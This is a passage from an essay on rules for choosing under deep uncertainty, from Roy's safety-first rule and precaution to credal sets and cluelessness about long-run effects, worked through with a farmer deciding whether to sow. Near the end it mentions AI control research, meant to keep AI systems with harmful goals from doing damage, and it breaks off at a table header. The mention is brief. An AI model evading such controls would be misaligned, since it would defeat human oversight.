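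Under Roy's rule, the grain beats any seed that has some chance of falling below −2, however good that seed might be, because the grain has no such chance. If lasting plenty were worth 1,000, the even spread would give the seed an average of 495 and only a 0.8% chance of disaster, but the farmer would still keep the grain.

A common compromise is to accept a limited chance of disaster and choose the act with the highest average among those that stay within the limit. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, shows that a fixed limit breaks the continuity and independence conditions of expected utility theory. Suppose lasting plenty is worth 90, so that sowing has an average of 40 and an 8% chance of ending below −2. A farmer with a limit of 5% must keep the grain. But if the farmer tosses a coin and sows only on heads, the chance of disaster is 4% and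 the average is 20.5, so under this rule the farmer should toss the coin rather than simply keep the grain. This is unreasonable, because a farmer who thinks sowing is too dangerous should not want to let a coin toss decide whether to sow.

Arzac recommends letting the chance of disaster trade off against the average. Following a result by the economist Harry Markowitz, he shows that an investor who cares only about these two things, and who satisfies the axioms, has a utility function of the form

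u(W) = W if W is at or above e, and W + c if W is below e,

where W is final wealth and c is a negative number. The investor treats crossing the line as an extra loss of fixed size. If the farmer's figures were money, sowing in the last example would be worth 40 + 0.08c, and a farmer who refused to sow would need a c of −487.5 or lower. That makes crossing the line almost five times as bad as the whole distance from the best result to the worst.

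There are several reasons to distrust a sharp line. Arzac finds no limit on the chance of ruin that we could call right for an investor in advance, and the choice of e is just as arbitrary. A sharp line also makes the small drop from −1.99 to −2.01 matter more than the much larger drop from −2.01 to −10. Suppose one seed has a 5% chance of −3 and another has a 4% chance of −10, and both are otherwise worth 1. Roy's rule selects the second, although its average is lower (0.56 against 0.8) and its bad result is far worse.

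In practice, the lowest endurable outcome is sometimes a sharp line, such as the point at which a company becomes bankrupt, but usually it is not. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities* quotes the anthropologist James Scott, who studied farmers in Asia and thought "danger zone" was a better name than "level" for the point at which subsistence fails.

If the numbers are already utilities, a veto also counts the disaster twice, because the farmer should have allowed for it when placing ruin at −10. This objection does not apply if the farmer rejects the continuity condition.

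### When every option might fall below the line

So far the grain has been safe, but suppose traders warn of a blight that could reach the island and spoil the village's food. Another year of grain could then be worth anything from −4 to 6. Its average is still 1, but its chance of falling below −2 is 2/10, or 20%. Leaving the field empty would be riskier still. A strict veto now forbids sowing the seed, keeping the grain, and leaving the field empty, so the farmer has no permitted option.

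The lawyer Cass Sunstein brought this charge against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which says we should act to prevent serious harm before we have proof of it. He argued that if a principle requires regulation whenever there is any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, it forbids both regulating and not regulating, because regulating carries such risks too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that this is a straw man, because most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal.

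The philosopher Catriona McKinnon's comparison of two worst cases in climate policy illustrates the reply. If we take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, we have wasted money that could have done good elsewhere. If we take none and the worst happens, survival on Earth may become very difficult. Setting the lowest endurable outcome between these two rules out only the policy of taking no precautions. The reply works less well for the farmer under threat of blight, because either act could lead to an outcome the village cannot endure.

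Peterson goes further than Sunstein, arguing that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule when made precise (Stewart 2025, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*). His critics answer that his proof assumes a complete list of outcomes and a view of which are more likely, and that precaution is meant for people who lack both.

The farmer can break the deadlock by minimising the chance of falling below the line. Roy's rule does this and ranks the grain first, because it carries a 20% chance of disaster against 40% for the seed. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster is less reliable. A 25% limit permits only the grain, but a 10% limit permits nothing, and the farmer then needs a second rule.

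### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when precaution is reasonable instead of requiring it everywhere. He borrowed conditions from John Rawls under which an agent may use maximin and judge each act by its worst result. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, they are:

- The agent cannot know the likelihoods of the outcomes, or has only very insecure estimates.
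- The agent cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. On climate change, he thinks people disagree mainly about whether the conditions hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable.

The farmer meets the first condition, and perhaps the third, if the village could not survive a result near −10. But lasting plenty is 9 units better than the grain, and a farmer who values it that highly cares about gains above the minimum. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply.

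If the best result were worth only 2, Gardiner's principle would apply, and the farmer would keep the grain. The midpoint rule gives the same answer, since the average of −10 and 2 is −4. In 2011, the philosopher Greg Bognar used this kind of agreement to argue that we don't need Gardiner's principle, because indifference combined with expected utility reaches the same verdicts and covers many more cases.

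Bognar's argument is sound for the midpoint rule, which always gives half the weight to the worst outcome. It is less secure when the agent spreads probability over a list of scenarios. Suppose the farmer lists twenty, and the seed is worth 2 in nineteen of them and −10 in one. With equal probabilities, the seed averages (38 − 10)/20 = 1.4, so the farmer should sow. Gardiner's principle still favours the grain, because the possible gain is small and the possible loss is unacceptable. Those who agree with Gardiner here can also raise the encyclopedia's objection that treating unknown chances as equal gives an illusion of control. Hansson calls this mistake the "tuxedo fallacy", in which the agent behaves as if the world were a casino with known odds.

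The fourth condition of Gardiner's principle keeps far-fetched disasters from determining every decision, as the choice of L does for the midpoint rule. Hopster observes that scholars on all sides of the debate seem to agree on this condition. But it is as hard to apply as L is to choose, because someone has to decide whether a plant that poisons the island's wells is a realistic possibility. *There is no core to precaution* doubts that any single rule can capture what careful people do, citing the varied precautions that navigators take.

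### Counting the futures that are good enough

People who plan for floods, energy supply or climate change often cannot find an option that is safe in every future. Many instead look for one that does well enough in as many futures as possible, a norm they call robust satisficing. *Tough enough* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines this norm as a rule for choice under deep uncertainty and focuses on Robust Decision Making, a set of methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation.

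Robalino and Lempert compared three ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. They built a computer model of an economy and searched for combinations of assumptions consistent with the evidence, which gave them 1,611 plausible futures. In each future they studied, they measured how far each policy fell short of the best of the three. This shortfall is the policy's regret, and a robust policy has small regret across a wide range of futures. They found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if, for example, people's preferences varied and early users could learn from trying a new technology.

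Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which each probability distribution that fits the evidence is a voter. Each voter approves every option whose expected utility is satisfactory under that distribution, and the option with the most approval wins. They prefer this to a rule on which each voter backs only its favourite, because dividing an option into versions can then split its votes. If 60% of the voters favour a mixed policy and 40% favour a tax, the mixed policy wins. If someone then divides the mixed policy into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax wins although no voter has changed its mind about the tax. Planners can subdivide a policy as finely as they like, so a rule that is sensitive to such divisions is of little use.

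Approval avoids the problem only if the standard for "satisfactory" is fixed. Suppose the farmer calls an act satisfactory when it comes within 3 units of the best available act. Adding a third sack of seed to the options could then make the grain unsatisfactory without changing the grain itself. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend an absolute threshold, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if we found out that it was unavoidable and that no available act would do better.

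An absolute threshold brings robust satisficing close to Roy's rule. Suppose the farmer spreads belief evenly over the seed's results. With a threshold of −2, the seed is good enough in 60% of cases and the grain in all of them, so the farmer keeps the grain. With a threshold of 2, the seed is good enough in 40% of cases and the grain in none, so the farmer sows the seed.

This calculation counts futures, which requires a way to measure how large a group of futures is. Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that such a measure is really a uniform probability distribution. In 1972, the operational researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted that their own robustness rule was equivalent to using equal probabilities and a utility of 1 for every acceptable outcome and 0 for every other. A planner might deny that a measure over distributions is a probability, because none of the distributions has to be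 the true one, but that argument doesn't work for futures, because exactly one of them will happen. A critic of the midpoint rule who turns to robust satisficing to escape the principle of indifference may therefore still be relying on it.

The norm can also seem to allow an act that is worse than another in every future, as long as both are good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the norm as a requirement and choosing among the acts that meet it on other grounds. That would suit the farmer well when several seeds are safe, since the farmer could then use the midpoint rule to choose among them.

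### An agent already near its floor

A floor usually makes an agent cautious, but the effect reverses once the status quo is below the floor. Suppose the blight has arrived and another year of grain is worth −4. The grain is now certain to leave the village below the floor of −2, while the seed has a 60% chance of at least reaching it. Under Roy's rule, the farmer should therefore sow the seed.

An exit has an even stronger effect on an agent whose status quo is exactly at the floor. Suppose s and e are both −2, and the seed can bring anything from −10 to −1. The midpoint is −5.5, so a farmer without an exit should not sow. With an exit, sowing is worth (1 + 4 − 40)/18, or about −1.94, so the farmer should sow, despite an eight in nine chance of gaining nothing. Whenever the status quo is no better than the exit, any act that might improve on it is worth trying. If someone else bears the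 results below −2, the farmer will impose a large expected loss on them for a tiny expected gain of their own.

Biologists have long used this reasoning to explain how animals look for food. A small bird in winter needs enough energy to survive the night. If it has just enough, it should choose a steady source of food, and if it has too little, it should gamble on a variable one. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, apply the idea to people who are struggling to meet their basic needs. They replace the sharp line with a smooth curve. If x is a person's resources relative to the threshold, their utility function is

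u(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), plus x/50 if x is above 0.

Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of gaining or losing 2 units. Someone at x = 1 has a utility of 0.75 and would average 0.64 by gambling, so they should refuse. Someone at x = −3 has a utility of 0.05 and would average 0.14, so they should accept. They should choose differently despite having the same utility function because the curve is steep near the threshold and almost flat well below it, which leaves the poorer person with little utility to lose.

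To test this, de Courson and colleagues used monthly surveys of 472 adults in France and Britain. Participants made seven choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum, which rose in steps from €100 to €700. Anyone who took the gamble more than four times had turned down a certain sum larger than the gamble's expected value of €400. This happened in 6% of all responses, but in 12% of responses from the 5% of the sample who felt most at risk of losing their home, job or livelihood. The same group was also more likely to refuse every gamble (24% compared with 17%).

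The model also predicts a V-shape, in which risk-taking falls as people get poorer and then rises again below the threshold. The evidence for this is mixed. The pattern appeared when the researchers used people's own sense of security and fitted two straight lines, but only 4% of responses lay below the turning point. It did not appear clearly when they used income and living costs, and smooth curves did not fit significantly better than a single straight line. The gambles were hypothetical, and anxiety from another cause could have affected both how secure people felt and how they chose. The survey is good evidence that hardship is associated with both extremes of risk-taking, but weaker evidence that a threshold is the reason.

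When desperate people take risks, others may be harmed. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities* models how people below the threshold may turn to theft, and how their neighbours may become violent to avoid being chosen as victims. An agent below its floor has an incentive to gamble even if others get hurt, so its willingness to act is poor evidence that the act is good. Making the status quo more bearable may do more good than forbidding the gamble. If relief from another island raised the farmer's year of grain from −4 back to 1, the grain would again be the safer choice under Roy's rule.

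## How other rules decide the same cases

Most well-known rules for choosing without probabilities also recommend that the farmer keep the grain. They do so for different reasons, and small changes to the case make them disagree. The original figures apply again from here on, so sowing the new seed is worth between −10 and 10, and another year of grain is worth 1.

### Worst cases, best cases and regrets

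The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, which ranks acts by their worst possible results. The worst result of sowing is −10, while keeping the grain always yields 1, so the farmer keeps the grain. The upper bound does not affect this choice, and the farmer would still keep the grain if the lower bound were 0.9.

Hurwicz's 1951 rule uses the best result as well as the worst. The agent gives the best result a weight α between 0 and 1, and gives the worst the remaining weight. Sowing then scores 10α − 10(1 − α) = 20α − 10, which is higher than the grain's value of 1 only if α is above 0.55. In general, the agent acts if and only if α is higher than (s − L)/(U − L), which is how far s lies along the range from L to U. A weight of 0 gives maximin, and a weight of one half gives the midpoint rule.

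An argument for a weight of one half is therefore an argument for the midpoint rule, and Binmore offers one in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*. In a simplified version, a bet pays 1 if the plant thrives and a fair red coin lands heads, or if the plant fails and a fair blue coin lands heads. The chance of winning is one half whether or not the plant thrives, so the bet should be worth 0.5. But the agent could instead consider the coins first. The bet wins if both land heads, loses if both land tails, and otherwise depends on the plant. The chance of winning then lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and Hurwicz's rule values the bet at 1/4 + α/2, which equals 0.5 only if α is one half.

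A cautious agent can avoid this problem by first calculating the bet's expected value for each probability that the plant thrives, and only then looking for the best and worst. Every one of those expected values is 0.5, so the agent gets 0.5 with any α.

Minimax regret, which Sinn credits to Niehans (1948) and Savage (1951), selects the act whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how far an act falls short of the best one available in a given state, as in Robalino and Lempert's study of climate policies. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend the rule for elected officials, who may have to justify a decision afterwards.

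| | If the seed turns out at −10 | If the seed turns out at 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sow the new seed | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Keep the grain | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Under minimax regret, the farmer keeps the grain. The largest regrets are s − L for sowing and U − s for keeping the grain, and the midpoint rule compares the same two quantities. Minimax regret, the midpoint rule and Hurwicz's rule with equal weights always agree when the choice is between one unknown act and a status quo of known value.

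Minimax regret and the midpoint rule can disagree once there is a third option. Suppose the traders also sell a tree that thrives and fails in the same conditions as the seed, but is worth 14 if it thrives and −20 if it fails. The largest regret is now 21 for the tree, 13 for the grain and still 11 for the seed, so under minimax regret the farmer should sow the seed. Adding the tree reverses this rule's choice between grain and seed, even though neither rule selects the tree. Under the midpoint rule, the tree averages −3 and the farmer still keeps the grain.

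Savage was untroubled by such reversals. He compared the agent to a banquet committee that has nearly settled on chicken, learns that goose is also available, and compromises on duck. Compromise may explain the committee's choice, but a lone farmer has nobody to compromise with.

### An act with three possible results

Suppose the farmer can distinguish three states, and sowing is worth −10 in one and 10 in each of the other two. If the states are equally likely, sowing averages about 3.33, so the farmer should sow. But the best and worst results have not changed, so the midpoint for sowing is still 0, and the largest regrets are still 11 for sowing and 9 for keeping the grain. The farmer therefore keeps the grain under the other two rules.

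Sowing is the better choice if the states are three winds and the farmer's evidence about them is balanced. But if the farmer has described one kind of success in two ways, the average of 3.33 counts that success twice.

*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a family of rules that use all the results without assigning probabilities to states. The agent ranks an act's results from worst to best and gives each place in the ranking a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the seed scores −4 + 3 + 3 = 2 and the farmer sows it. A seed worth −10, −10 and 10 would score −4, although its midpoint is also 0. Equal weights give the same verdicts as equal probabilities, and a weight of 0 for the middle place gives Hurwicz's rule. An agent can therefore be cautious and still take the middle results into account, but needs a list of states and a weight for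 every place in the ranking.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

An agent may know something about the probabilities without being able to settle on one distribution. Suppose sowing will bring lasting plenty with probability p, and ruin otherwise. Its expected utility is 20p − 10, which is higher than the grain's 1 if p is above 0.55. If the farmer's credal set includes every p from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected utility of sowing ranges from −2 to 6.

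Hill describes several ways to choose with such a set. Under maximin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, the agent judges each act by its lowest expected utility. For sowing, the lowest is −2, so the farmer keeps the grain. An agent who gives the lowest and highest expected utilities equal weight values sowing at 2, and sows. Under maximality, an agent may choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Sowing has the higher expected utility under some of the farmer's distributions, and keeping the grain does under others, so the farmer may choose either.

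If the farmer admits every distribution over the range from −10 to 10, the expected utility of sowing could be anything in that range, so maximality again permits both sowing and keeping the grain. It rules out leaving the field empty, because that is worth 0, which is less than keeping the grain is worth under every distribution. If p were between 0.6 and 0.8, sowing would be worth at least 2, and the farmer would have to sow.

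The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, E-admissibility, which permits an act only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Suppose the red seed is worth 10 in a wet year and −10 in a dry one, the white seed is worth the reverse, and the grain is worth −1 in either. At least one of the seeds has an expected utility of 0 or more whatever the chance of a wet year, so the grain is never best and fails Levi's test. But neither seed beats the grain under every distribution, so maximality still permits the grain.

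Maximin expected utility can make an agent extremely cautious. Hill points out that someone who admits every possible mix of balls in the uncounted urn would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones than on black from the uncounted one. A narrower set of probabilities avoids this, but it is then unclear what the set represents. Suppose a neighbour allows p to run only from 0.6 to 0.8, and therefore sows. The neighbour may have better evidence than the farmer, or may mind uncertainty less. Either could explain the smaller set, so the set does not represent belief alone. Hill notes that this is awkward in areas such as climate policy, where experts are meant to supply the facts and the public the values.

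### Bewley's inertia

Maximality permits the farmer two acts. In economics, the best-known way of choosing between them is the inertia assumption in Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002). Under this assumption, the agent stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution in the set, so the farmer keeps the grain.

The choice now depends on what the farmer already grows. A farmer with the same beliefs who already grew the new plant would keep growing it, because the grain isn't better under every distribution either. Under maximin expected utility, that farmer would switch to the grain.

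Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", and accepts that an agent could just as rationally choose an alternative that it cannot rank against the status quo. He defends inertia as protection against exploitation. Suppose the farmer can't rank the seed against a year of grain, and swaps the grain for the seed. A trader then offers to swap the seed for a year of grain, less a small fee. The farmer can't rank this offer against the seed either and might accept, ending up with grain worth 0.9 instead of 1. A farmer with inertia would avoid this loss by refusing the first swap. But a farmer who remembered having had the grain could also avoid it by refusing to buy the grain back at a loss, so the danger of exploitation is a weak reason for inertia.

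Inertia does help explain why people often disagree but seldom bet. If two people each assign a single probability to the plant thriving, and those probabilities differ, there are odds at which both should want to bet. In Bewley's theory, each person has a range of probabilities, and they bet only if one person's lowest is above the other's highest. A farmer who puts the chance between 0.4 and 0.8 and a neighbour who puts it between 0.2 and 0.5 would not agree on any bet, because their ranges overlap.

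An agent with inertia may still be able to combine risky options into a safe one. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a paper from Australia's central bank, shows that a mixture of two gambles can beat the status quo even if neither gamble does so alone. Suppose the red seed is worth 10 in a wet year and −6 in a dry one, and the white seed is worth the reverse. Neither beats the grain under every distribution. But if half a field of each is worth the average of the two, planting both brings 2 in any year, so the farmer should do it.

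### What each rule gives up

These rules can be compared by which of Milnor's axioms an agent must give up to follow them. One axiom, column linearity, requires that the choice stay the same if every act gains or loses the same amount in one state. In the case with three states, suppose a storm in the second state would reduce the farmer's payoff by 4, whichever crop is planted. The seed is now worth −10, 6 and 10, and the grain 1, −3 and 1. The seed's midpoint is still 0, but the grain's falls from 1 to −1, so an agent who compares midpoints switches to the seed. It is hard to see why the storm should affect the choice, since it does the same damage to either crop. With equal probabilities both averages fall by 4/3, and under minimax regret the regrets stay the same, so neither of these rules leads the farmer to switch.

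Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates Milnor's theorems. They concern an agent that ranks all acts, keeps that ranking consistent when options are added or removed, prefers an act that is better in every state, and ignores how states are labelled. If the agent also accepts column linearity, it must treat the states as equally likely. If it instead ignores duplicated states, is unaffected by the choice of zero and unit for the utility scale, and ranks acts continuously, it must use Hurwicz's rule with some fixed α. If this second agent also never considers an even mixture of two equally good acts worse than the acts themselves, it must use maximin.

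| Rule | Seed between −10 and 10 | Seed worth −10, 10 and 10 in three states | A condition the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Keep the grain | Keep the grain | An act that is better in some state and worse in none ranks higher |
| Hurwicz with α = 1/2 | Keep the grain | Keep the grain | The same, and column linearity |
| Minimax regret | Keep the grain | Keep the grain | Adding an option does not reverse the ranking of the others |
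| Equal probabilities for states | No verdict without a list of states | Sow | Duplicating a state changes nothing |
| Maximality, with every distribution | Either | Either | Any two acts can be ranked |
| Maximality with inertia | Keep the grain | Keep the grain | The same, and the choice does not depend on the starting point |

Column linearity and the irrelevance of duplicates both look reasonable, but an agent who meets Milnor's other conditions can't satisfy both. For someone with a good list of states, column linearity is the better one to keep, because the storm example is hard to dismiss. Someone with only two bounds has no such list, and so loses less by giving up column linearity.

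### Harsanyi and Rawls

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls disagreed about a larger choice with the same structure. Both asked what basic rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. Harsanyi thought each person should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so choose the society with the highest average utility. Rawls thought people should use maximin and accept only inequalities that benefit the worst off. Rawls measured shares of basic goods instead of utility, but the two rules still differ in the same way.

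Suppose a village of ten can choose between two constitutions. Under a competitive one, nine people would have 9 and one would have 2. Under an equal one, everyone would have 4. Harsanyi would choose the competitive constitution, which averages 8.3, and Rawls the equal one. If competition instead left nine people with 2 and one with 9, the average would be 2.7, and Harsanyi would choose equality too. The midpoint between 2 and 9 is 5.5 in both versions, which is more than 4, so someone using the midpoint rule would choose competition even when nine of the ten people would have only 2.

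Harsanyi's equal probabilities have a firmer basis than the farmer's, because nobody has to decide how to divide a population into people. Maskin applies results about states to societies by letting each state stand for one person. The irrelevance of duplicates then means that the number of people who share a fate makes no difference, which is much harder to accept than the same claim about states.

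Rawls defended maximin for a choice that meets the special conditions Gardiner later borrowed, not for everyday decisions. He also thought people should agree only to terms they could keep if they turned out to be worst off. That consideration doesn't apply to a decision about one harvest, unless the harvest could ruin the village.

The dispute also depends on how well we can measure utility. Maskin considers agents who rank all acts, prefer an act that is better in some state and worse in none, ignore labels, and ignore any state in which all the acts do equally well. If differences in utility are meaningful and the ranking is continuous, such agents must treat the states as equally likely. If only the order of the outcomes is meaningful, Maskin shows that they must use one of two rules. Leximin compares the worst results, then the next worst if those are tied, and so on. The other rule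 starts from the best results and works down. An agent who does not always choose as if the best will happen must use leximin. A farmer who can say only that ruin is worse than the grain, and the grain worse than plenty, therefore has a reason, independent of any bounds, to keep the grain.

### Decisiveness and arbitrariness

A rule that always produces a verdict usually needs an input the evidence doesn't supply, such as a weight for the best case, a list of states or a pair of bounds. An agent who uses a credal set doesn't have to choose one probability, but still has to decide how wide the set should be. If it is too narrow, the agent assumes knowledge they lack, and if it is too wide, it may permit nearly every action. Kyburg, in *In Defence of Intervals*, argues that a way of representing uncertainty is useful only if it ordinarily rules out some actions.

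Loui, Feldman and Kyburg (1985), in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, propose choosing the width of the intervals according to the decision at hand. The agent starts with wide intervals that are very unlikely to be wrong. If these don't settle the choice, the agent accepts a higher risk of error, which usually gives narrower intervals, and tries again. The agent stops at the first set of intervals that settles the choice, or gives up when the risk of error becomes intolerable.

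Their example is a forager who has found a berry. Eating it is worth 10 if the berry is good and −30 if it is bad. Leaving it is worth −10 if the forager gets hungry later and 0 otherwise. The forager has eaten four such berries, all good, and got hungry on three of 14 trips. At 99% confidence, the chance that the berry is good lies between 0.35 and 1, and the chance of hunger between 0 and 0.55. Eating is worth between −16 and 10 (the paper prints −16.8, apparently a slip) and leaving the berry between −5.5 and 0. These ranges overlap, so they don't settle the choice. At 75% confidence, the intervals for the two chances narrow to 0.75–1 and 0.15–0.3. Eating is now worth at least 0 and leaving the berry at most −1.5, so the forager eats.

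Comparing midpoints at 99% confidence would have given the opposite answer, to leave the berry, because the midpoint is −2.75 for leaving it and −3 for eating it. The midpoint rule treats all values in an interval as equally credible, although much of the width here comes from requiring near certainty on the evidence of only four berries.

The proposal makes the choice of interval width less arbitrary, because the agent accepts no more risk of error than the decision requires. It also doesn't commit the agent to the narrower intervals afterwards. But a 25% risk of error is high when a berry might be poisonous, and someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Loui and colleagues tie the limit to the stakes, so a bet at odds of 20 to 1 requires a risk below 5%. They also admit that later intervals need not lie inside earlier ones. A forager might put the chance that the berry is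 good between 0.6 and 0.8, then learn that the light is misleading and revise it to between 0.3 and 0.4, so the verdict can depend on where the search stops.

The method needs data. The forager had eaten four berries, but the farmer has never seen the new plant grow, and with no observations the interval runs from 0 to 1 at every level of confidence. The farmer could first sow a few seeds in pots and apply the method to the results.

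## Far-reaching consequences and the charge of paralysis

By testing the new plant in pots, the farmer could learn how it grows, but not everything that would follow from growing it. A village that eats better raises more children, who sail to other islands and have descendants. A farmer who cares only about the next few harvests can ignore these effects, but for an agent who gives equal weight to everyone who will ever live, most of what matters about an act may lie in consequences that nobody can foresee.

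In 2000, James Lenman argued that this leaves us clueless about which acts have the best consequences. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the worry with a story passed on by a priest in Passau. The priest's predecessor as head of music at the cathedral, Johann Kühberger, said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

Few rescues have such momentous consequences, but Greaves argues that even trivial acts have lasting effects. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you change the timing of the rest of both your journeys. You delay some people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost always changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so everything that child and the child's descendants do follows partly from your decision to stop.

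### Why remote effects neither fade nor balance out

The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of an act soon die away, which Smart compared to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people who exist because you stopped at the roadside grows with each generation.

The good and bad effects may not balance, though others hope they will. Suppose an act has n remote effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, independently of the others. The total will on average be about 0.8√n away from zero, which is 8 for a hundred effects and 800 for a million. Most of the effects cancel out, but the remainder grows with the number of effects, while the good you did for the old lady stays the same size.

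Greaves therefore accepts part of Lenman's case. Nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

### When unknown effects cancel in expectation

Greaves denies that this matters for the choice, because an agent should compare expected values. Helping might lead, through a long chain of events, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But walking past might lead there through an exactly matching chain, and the agent has no reason to think either chain more likely. Suppose the dictator would reduce total utility by a million units and each chain has a probability of one in a billion. Each act then has an expected loss of 0.001 units from its chain. These losses cancel when the acts are compared, so helping has the higher expected value because of the good it does.

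The possible good and bad distant effects of an act cancel out only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. Suppose helping someone is worth 1 unit, and the distant effects could be a gain or a loss of a million units. If the loss were more probable than the gain by just one in a million, that difference would cancel the whole benefit of helping.

Lenman objects that the argument relies on the principle of indifference, which leads to contradictions when we can divide up the possibilities in several ways. Greaves answers that those contradictions refute only an unrestricted version of the principle. She argues that without some form of it, we could not criticise someone who was 90% sure that helping, rather than walking past, leads to the dictator, but who admitted to having no reason for this. She adds that doctors interpret trials and tests with statistics that start from even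 probabilities. This point is weaker, since doctors often know how common a disease is. Greaves admits that nobody has stated the correct restricted principle, but she thinks we can recognise clear cases without it.

Her argument rests on weaker assumptions than the midpoint rule. She assumes that each act is equally likely to have a given remote effect, which requires no view about how good or bad such effects can be. The midpoint rule gives equal weight to the best and worst ends of a range, even when the two are unrelated.

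### Bednets and competing reasons

Greaves calls a case complex when we have some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. The standard estimate of the charity's cost-effectiveness counted only the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent.

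Saving a child adds one person to the population, and later perhaps that person's children. But parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer children. Mogensen cites some studies in which lower birth rates fully offset the lives saved and others in which they offset them only partly. Even if we knew the effect on population, we would have to decide whether it was good. More people put more strain on the natural world, but they also produce more inventions. Foreign funding might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

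The arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few rest on different evidence about different things. Because the two sets of arguments are not symmetrical, Greaves concludes that the principle of indifference does not help here. No plausible principle requires us to be 50% confident of a claim whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

The donor's position also differs from that of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay. A sensible ass would pick either pile without unease, but many donors remain uneasy. Greaves represents the donor's belief by a credal set and considers three rules for choosing when its members disagree. The first permits both acts, which makes the donor's position look just like the ass's. The second permits neither, and the donor might as well pick arbitrarily. On the third, it is indeterminate which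 act is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising account of the unease, because the donor has to act even though there is no determinate fact about which act is permissible.

She then questions her own account. People face the same sort of competing reasons when they choose careers or decide whether to have children, and most manage without deep distress. Either donors worry too much, or the three conditions do not fully explain their unease.

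### Mogensen's argument from maximality

Mogensen compares the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child, with the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets that cost about $4.50 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the nets save a young child's life for roughly $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that people who want to do the most good should pay for nets.

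Mogensen thinks this does not follow, because the long-term effects of each donation matter far more than the life saved or the wish granted. If it is better for more happy lives to exist, lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, on a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. At that rate, raising the risk by one part in 10¹⁶ would cancel the value of saving one life. Nobody can say whether bednets raise or lower the risk by that much.

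According to Mogensen, evidence this poor doesn't justify a single probability function. A reasonable donor's credal set should be wide enough that at least one of its members gives Make-A-Wish a higher expected value than the bednets. Under maximality, the donor is then not required to prefer either one.

The argument depends on maximality, and Mogensen describes that rule's faults. A pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga illustrates one of them. The first bet loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees $5. If the event has probability p, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and the second 25p − 10. For an agent whose credal set runs from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities and a negative one at others. Maximality therefore lets the agent refuse the first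 bet and then the second, giving up a guaranteed $5. Mogensen keeps the rule because he finds faults at least as serious in the alternatives.

The result could change once there are more than two charities. Suppose a distribution favours Make-A-Wish because it implies that bednets cause harmful population growth. Under that distribution, a family planning charity might be better still. If some other charity is better than Make-A-Wish under every distribution, even if it isn't always the same one, Levi's stricter test rules out Make-A-Wish, although maximality may still permit it. Mogensen doubts that we know of suitable charities with well-tested effects.

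He also admits that he can't prove a donor's credal set must be so wide, and says the argument rests largely on intuition. He claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out. He is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations are correct, and his argument shows only that they lack a satisfactory defence.

### The unawareness argument

Mogensen's donor can at least list the possible effects. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we have not even thought of many effects that matter, and have thought of others only in outline. "Benevolent people settle other planets", for example, covers countless futures of very different value. His argument has three premises:

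1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone affected, we need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could weigh all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect that this value would be higher, lower or equal. It would be arbitrary to fill the gap with an exact number or a best guess.
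3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

It follows that concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason, on balance, to prefer any act to any other.

DiGiovanni illustrates the third premise with research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are harmful. He divides the long-run future into four kinds and guesses how the research would change the probability of each. One combination of guesses is:

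| Long-run future | Change in probability | Value |
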